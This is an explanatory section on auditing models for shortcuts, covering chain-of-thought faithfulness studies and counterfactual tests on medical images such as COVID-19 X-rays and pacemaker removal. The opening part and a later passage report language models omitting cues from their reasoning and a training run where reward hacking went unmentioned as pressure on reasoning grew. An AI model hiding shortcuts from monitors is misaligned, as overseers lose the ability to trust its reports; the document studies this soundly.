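Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the reasoning mentions a cue, an auditor has a lead without computing anything. But a model can produce plausible reasoning that leaves out what determined the answer.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation includes what influenced its answer by planting a cue in the question. Suppose a model answers C, but changes to B when the user adds "I think it's B". A complete explanation should mention the user's remark. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran this kind of test on multiple-choice questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1, which had been trained to reason at length, described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. The training evidently helped,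 but R1 still often left out the cue.

How often a model acknowledges a cue also depends on the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. This is a problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, because a shortcut usually leads to the right answer on the data at hand and so resembles a helpful hint.

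A model's reasoning can be unreliable even when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions between a model's answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and a general tendency to answer "yes" could explain both answers. Models trained to reason did better than others but still had this problem.

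Training can make these omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which the content of the model's written reasoning could directly affect its reward. A shortcut here is a way of earning a high score without doing the task as intended, often called reward hacking. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

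Suppose there were 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned. If the total also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but someone who monitored only the wording would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure, which suggests that the pressure, not training in general, caused the drop.

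## Confirming a suspected shortcut by changing the cue

An explanation that highlights a hospital tag suggests that the model uses the tag. If so, changing the tag while leaving the rest of the image unchanged should change the output. Auditors can run this test without trusting the explanation, much as Pfungst tested whether the horse Hans was responding to his posture by staying bent forward past the 13th tap.

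Researchers can test whether a trained model relies on a suspected cue by adding the cue to inputs that lack it, removing it from inputs that have it, or building test data in which it no longer accompanies the label. They can also retrain without the cue, but that produces a different model. If the new model does well, the task can be done without the cue, but the original model may still have depended on it.

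### A worked example

Suppose a model looks for a lesion on X-rays, and its attribution maps highlight a tag. Auditors gather X-rays of all four kinds and count how often the model reports a lesion:

| | With the tag | Without the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Healthy | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Adding the tag raises the rate by 0.35 for patients with a lesion and by 0.50 for healthy patients. The lesion raises it by 0.40 when the tag is present and by 0.55 when it isn't. The model therefore uses both the shortcut and the intended signal, since changing either one alone changes the rate.

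An ordinary test mixes the four rates. If a share *a* of the lesion images and a share *b* of the healthy images have the tag, the balanced accuracy is

$$\tfrac12\big[(0.60+0.35a) + 1-(0.05+0.50b)\big] = 0.775 + 0.175a - 0.25b.$$

The same model can then get very different scores:

| Test data | *a* | *b* | Balanced accuracy | A model that uses only the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag accompanies the lesion, as in training | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
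| Tag unrelated to the lesion | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Tag accompanies healthy images | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Tag removed from every image | 0 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

On data like the training data, the model is almost indistinguishable from one that uses only the tag. Breaking the link between the tag and the label reveals the difference. The fall from 0.91 to 0.74 shows that the score depended on the tag, and the score stays well above 0.50 because the model also detects lesions.

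Reversing the link between the cue and the diagnosis is a harsher test. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) uses it to compare ways of correcting models. In one task, models must detect fluid around the lungs when the link between the patient's sex and the diagnosis is reversed between training and testing.

If the auditors get the four rates by sorting existing X-rays into tagged and untagged, the tagged patients may have larger lesions, and part of the 0.95 would be due to the lesions rather than the tag. Pasting the tag onto untagged X-rays avoids this, because the auditors can compare the same X-ray with and without the tag. It also gives them more data. If 10 of 100 healthy X-rays have a tag, a rate of 0.55 among those 10 has a standard error of about 0.16. Pasting the tag onto the other 90 reduces the standard error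 to 0.05.

But a pasted tag also adds sharp edges and covers whatever was underneath, so the auditors should paste in something else of the same size and see how much that changes the output.

### The COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, many teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* and used nearly every method in this section to find out what the networks had learned.

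The usual training set took its positive cases from one source and its negative cases from another, so any consistent difference between the sources perfectly predicted the label. In the version that DeGrave and colleagues assembled, the positives were 408 X-rays that other researchers had collected from journal figures and websites, and the negatives were 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. The team also made a second data set that looked safer, with 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the same region of Spain.

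They trained networks on each data set and tested them on both, with no patient's X-rays in both the training and test data. The AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995 on new patients from the training sources, but 0.76 and 0.70 on the other data set. The networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing, and training on the Spanish data did not prevent the drop.

A drop like this doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut, so the team looked at other explanations. Simpler networks had the same gap, so network size didn't explain it. The labels might also have meant different things, since an X-ray that appears in a journal probably shows visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the team relabelled the Spanish X-rays so that only those with signs a radiologist had noted counted as positive.

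The attribution maps came from Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges, or the diaphragm. Radiologists don't usually look for COVID-19 in any of these places.

They then trained two image generators, one to make negative X-rays look like positive ones and the other to do the reverse. Converting an X-ray and then converting it back had to return roughly the original. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. When the team gave the converted X-rays to the classifiers, the predictions usually switched.

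The switch shows that the generators changed something the classifiers used, but not which change mattered, because the lungs, markers and borders all changed together. To find out, the team edited one thing at a time. The table gives their published examples, with the log-odds converted to probabilities.

| Edit | Log-odds of COVID-19 | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray receives the side marker of a positive one | −13.86 to −0.01 | One in a million to 50% |
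| Positive X-ray receives the side marker of a negative one | 10.00 to 4.37 | 99.995% to 98.8% |
| Shoulders of a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | −11.24 to −4.77 | 0.001% to 0.8% |

As a control, they swapped or moved 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as editing the marker did. For each of the other two edits, about four in 1,000 random patches had a larger effect, so the score changes were very unlikely to come from editing alone.

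None of the three edits moved the probability past 50%, so an auditor who counted only changed diagnoses would have found nothing, even though one marker moved the prediction for an X-ray from near certainty to about even odds. The positive X-ray remained positive because other evidence, whether from the lungs or from other shortcuts, supported that diagnosis. When several cues support the same diagnosis, it's better to record how far the output moves than whether the diagnosis changes.

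DeGrave and colleagues also warn against trusting the performance that remained on external data. In both data sets, networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and patient positioning differed between positives and negatives. A shortcut based on these cues would therefore still work on the external data. The team concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease, which is reasonable, but they didn't measure that share separately.

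The later journal version covered hundreds of networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek told the magazine that network design made little difference, while better data made a large one. The team advised that each hospital supply both positive and negative cases.

A follow-up, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, supports this advice. It used classifiers that each detect one type of cue. In its tests, sharpness and contrast could separate the classes in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other types of shortcuts.

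### Removing a pacemaker with a diffusion model

Swapping a printed letter takes a few minutes in an image editor. Removing a pacemaker is harder, because its wires run across the heart and someone has to fill in what lies behind them. Weng, Pegios and colleagues automated such edits in 2024 with FastDiME, a method described in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*.

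FastDiME changes only the suspected cue in an image, and the auditor then compares the disease classifier's outputs for the original and changed versions. Most other counterfactual methods change an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a person then has to work out what the change means.

The edits come from a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images by removing a little of it at a time:

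1. Add noise to the X-ray until much of the detail is gone.
2. Remove the noise step by step. At each step, use the gradient of a separate pacemaker detector to push the image towards "no pacemaker", and penalise differences from the original.
3. In the later steps, find the pixels that have changed noticeably and restore the others from the original.

The pacemaker detector works badly on noisy images. An earlier method, DiME, therefore ran a complete denoising process at every step just to give the detector a clean picture. FastDiME estimates the clean picture directly:

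$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\bar\epsilon$ is the network's estimate of the noise in it, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains. This cut the time for 1,000 face images from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers on data in which the cue appeared in 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive images and, correspondingly, 0%, 25% or 50% of the negative images. At 50%, the cue carried no information about the label. They then added or removed the cue in balanced test images and measured the average absolute change in the predicted probability.

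| Diagnosis and cue | AUC of the 100% model: same mix, balanced | Change at 100% | Change at 75% | Change at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 0.98, 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 0.98, 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion, ruler | 0.98, 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 0.98, 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The ranking is right in every row, but the last column isn't zero. With pacemakers, the 75% model scored 0.15 and the balanced model 0.12, so an auditor who saw only the 0.15 couldn't have drawn a conclusion. The absolute change counts shifts in both directions, including random ones. The average signed change is clearer. Removing the pacemaker lowered the predicted probability by 0.40 in the 100% model and by 0.14 in the 75% model, and raised it by 0.01 in the balanced model.

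It helps to both add and remove the cue, because a small response to one edit can mean that the edit failed. In the 100% model, adding a chest drain raised the predicted probability of a collapsed lung by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The fall in AUC from 0.98 to 0.65 fits heavy reliance on drains, so the removals may have left traces of the tube.

The opposite error occurs when an edit changes more than the cue. An image generator trained on data in which pacemakers and enlarged hearts often appear together may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. A sound classifier would then lower its score because the heart is smaller, but would appear to rely on pacemakers. Weng and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the pacemaker detector only on patients with the disease and by restoring the pixels outside the edited area. They still show examples of faces where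 every method they tried changed more than the smile. On average, FastDiME's smile edits altered about three labelled facial attributes.

The balanced model can also help check the edits. It should not rely on the cue, so a consistent change in its predictions suggests that the edit has altered something else. In the three medical tasks, its average signed changes were all 0.04 or less. For smiles, removing the cue shifted the prediction by 0.09. Perhaps the edits altered people's apparent age in other ways, or perhaps smiling itself affects it. For X-rays, auditors could also measure the width of the heart before and after each edit.

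### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

Nobody can cut age out of an X-ray, because it affects the bones, heart and soft tissue together. In the shortcut testing that Brown and colleagues introduced in 2023, researchers change the model instead of the image. They add a second output that predicts age from the same internal features as the diagnosis, and retrain the model several times. Each time, the shared features follow the gradient

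$$\nabla L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda\,\nabla L_{\text{age}}$$

with a different value of *λ*. A positive value makes the features carry more information about age, while a negative one pushes that information out. The researchers then measure how well age can be predicted from each model's features, how accurate the diagnosis is, and how fairly the model treats different age groups.

Suppose four such models predict age with average errors of 4, 7, 10 and 13 years. The gap in missed cases between older and younger patients is 12, 9, 6 and 3 percentage points, and the AUC for the disease is always about 0.85. The gap shrinks as the models retain less information about age, and the AUC doesn't fall, so using age is a shortcut by Brown and colleagues' definition. If the gap stayed at 9 points in all four models, it would probably have another cause, such as poorer images of older patients.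 If the AUC fell steeply, age would be contributing a lot to the diagnosis and would not be a shortcut by their definition.

A single probe can't distinguish these cases, but shortcut testing has limitations too. A strongly negative *λ* can damage features that have little to do with age, and a change in fairness might come from that damage. The results also describe a set of retrained models, and the model used in the hospital may not behave like any of them.

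### Why identity is hard to change

Shortcut testing is hard to apply to identity. If each person has only one label, removing information about identity also removes information about the diagnosis, as with concept erasure.

Editing a patient's identity in an EEG is also hard. Removing a tag clearly leaves the same patient without the tag, but replacing one patient's identity with another's requires knowing which parts of the recording reflect the person and which reflect the illness. Anyone who could separate them would already have solved the diagnostic problem, so auditors have to use substitutes for this edit.

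The best test is to record the same person under both labels, which keeps identity constant. The size of the change in the output matters as well as its direction. Suppose a stress detector gives Anna 0.82 when she is stressed and 0.80 at rest, and gives Ben 0.31 and 0.29. The output differs by 0.02 between the two states and by 0.51 between the two people. The detector ranks each person's recordings correctly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would label Anna stressed and Ben relaxed in both.

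For a lasting disease, researchers could look for people who were recorded before they fell ill. But those recordings would be older and might come from a different device, so the comparison would also need people who stayed healthy over the same period.

Another substitute is to test on new subjects. A personal trait can match the label by coincidence in one cohort, but the same trait is much less likely to match it in a second. In the earlier example with 14 people and 100 unrelated traits, at least one trait was likely to match the label in 12 or more people. Once a model relies on one such trait, the chance that the trait also matches in the same direction in at least 12 of 14 new people is about 0.6%.

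That calculation assumes that the trait and the disease are unrelated. If both studies recruit patients at a clinic and healthy volunteers at a university, the volunteers will be younger both times. The COVID-19 networks had the same problem with patient positioning. Researchers should therefore recruit the second cohort in a different way, or match its patients and healthy people on measurable traits.

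Identity-swapped inputs come closest to a real intervention. Software can convert one speaker's voice into another's, as in the test of voice deepfake detectors described earlier, or put one person's face on another's head. For EEG, researchers could give Anna's recording the 1/f background of Ben's. This would swap identity only partially, because people remain recognisable from other features. It might also change signs of the disease, since the background may carry those too.

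A swap needs at least three checks. A separate recognition model should identify the result as the new person. A measurement that doesn't depend on the audited model, such as a clinician's rating of a tremor in the voice, should stay the same. The auditors should also convert some recordings from Anna to Anna to see how much the software itself affects the output. By contrast, Weng and colleagues wanted to change a smile without changing the person, and a face-verification system accepted 99.8% of FastDiME's edited faces as the same person.

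### Checking again after a correction

Once a test has confirmed a shortcut, developers usually try to train it away, and the corrected model then needs an audit of its own. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, describe a procedure called Reveal2Revise that makes this a loop:

1. Reveal: cluster the model's explanations or internal features, and have an expert look for groups that share an irrelevant cue.
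2. Model the cue: find a direction in the model's activations that represents it, rank the other images along that direction, and have someone check those at the top. Refit the direction with the new examples.
3. Revise: train or edit the model so that it no longer responds to that direction, or to the pixels where the cue appears.
4. Re-evaluate the model, and start again if necessary.

The ranking in step 2 saves a lot of labelling. It found images that earlier annotators had missed, both skin photographs with rulers and chest X-rays with pacemakers.

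In step 4, Pahde and colleagues compare accuracy on clean images with accuracy after they insert the cue into images of every class. They also compute how far the cue's TCAV score is from 0.5, where a distance of 0 is supposed to mean that the model is not sensitive to the cue. The table shows the results for one correction method, which removes the cue's direction only from images that seem to contain the cue.

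| Images and planted cue | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, cue in every class | Distance of TCAV score from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, black microscope border | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Endoscopy, timestamp | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Chest X-rays, extra brightness | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.30 |

The skin model looks the least sensitive to its cue by TCAV score, but inserting the cue lowered its accuracy by 27 percentage points, compared with 5 for each of the other models. Some of that loss may not come from the shortcut, because a black border can cover part of a lesion. The TCAV score also measures how often a cue pushes the output in one direction, not how strongly. Even so, someone who checked only the TCAV score would have been least concerned about the model that did worst when the cue appeared in every class.

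Which corrections work best is still unclear. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five of them under difficult conditions. Most of their data sets had only 800 training images, and as few as eight in a group that broke the link between cue and label. The methods were:

- DFR, which retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers from each group.
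- Group DRO, which trains the model to lower its loss on the worst group.
- P-ClArC, which removes the cue's direction from the activations.
- RR-ClArC, which penalises the model for responding to that direction.
- CFKD, which generates counterfactual images, asks a teacher whether the true class has changed, and adds those where it hasn't to the training data.

The last three rely on explanation methods. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, for six of the nine settings. In the "even" versions, the cue predicted both classes. In the "uneven" version, it was rare in one class and appeared half the time in the other.

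| Task and cue | Before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background (even) | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Smile, watermark (even) | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender (even) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint (even) | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
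| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour tint (uneven) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles, size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine settings, and explanation-based methods won all but one. The comparison favours CFKD in one respect, because its teacher is meant to be a human expert but here was a network trained on unbiased data, which a developer with a shortcut problem wouldn't have. Bender also helped to invent CFKD. DFR mostly had to learn from 32 images that the model already classified correctly, which left little to correct, although its inventors recommend using fresh images.

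The other four methods need to know which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender identified those images with SpRAy instead of using the true cue labels, RR-ClArC's result for smiles fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. For gender, they couldn't get usable groups from SpRAy because it tended to sort the faces by background colour. In the tissue images, SpRAy picked up a black bar on a few samples instead of the tint. Choosing the best version of a corrected model was also unreliable because the validation data often had only two images from each rare group.

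A correction can also remove a shortcut without teaching the model anything to replace it. Repeating the four-rate test shows whether this has happened. Suppose the lesion detector from the start of this section now reports a lesion at rates of 0.62, 0.60, 0.06 and 0.05. The tag has almost no effect, but the model still misses about four lesions in ten. Its balanced accuracy is about 0.78 however the tags are distributed, so the correction has made it more predictable but no better at finding lesions.

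An attribution map is much weaker evidence at this stage, especially if the correction worked by changing the map. Some methods penalise large gradients in the area of the tag. Suppose *w* is the tag's visibility, from 0 to 1, and the model's output stays at 0 until *w* = 0.4, rises steeply to 1 at *w* = 0.6, and stays there. Real images have either no tag or a complete one, and the gradient is zero in both cases. The penalty is therefore satisfied and the map doesn't highlight the tag, but painting out the tag still changes the output from 1 to 0.

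A trained network may not arrive at this solution, but the penalty does not prevent it. Something similar happened with a language model in the Gemini training run described earlier, where pressure on the written reasoning left more shortcuts unmentioned. The uneven version of the tissue images is a milder case. When RR-ClArC penalised the model for responding to the tint, average accuracy fell from 75.4% to 75.1%, although worst-group accuracy rose from 42.1% to 54.9%.

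The model may also switch to another cue. Once the tag is gone, it could use the image contrast produced by the same hospital's scanner, and the explanation map would look fine to anyone checking only for tags. Checking accuracy may not be enough either. Müller and Berens found that corrected models differed in how well they internally separated the disease from the confounding attribute, but the classification scores didn't reveal this.

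The second audit should therefore use tests that played no part in the correction. If the developers trained with pasted tags, the auditors can paint out real ones. If the developers penalised gradients during training, the auditors can hide parts of the image and rerun the model. The auditors should also keep back some X-rays in which the tag and the lesion point to different diagnoses, and not let the developers use them to choose between model versions.
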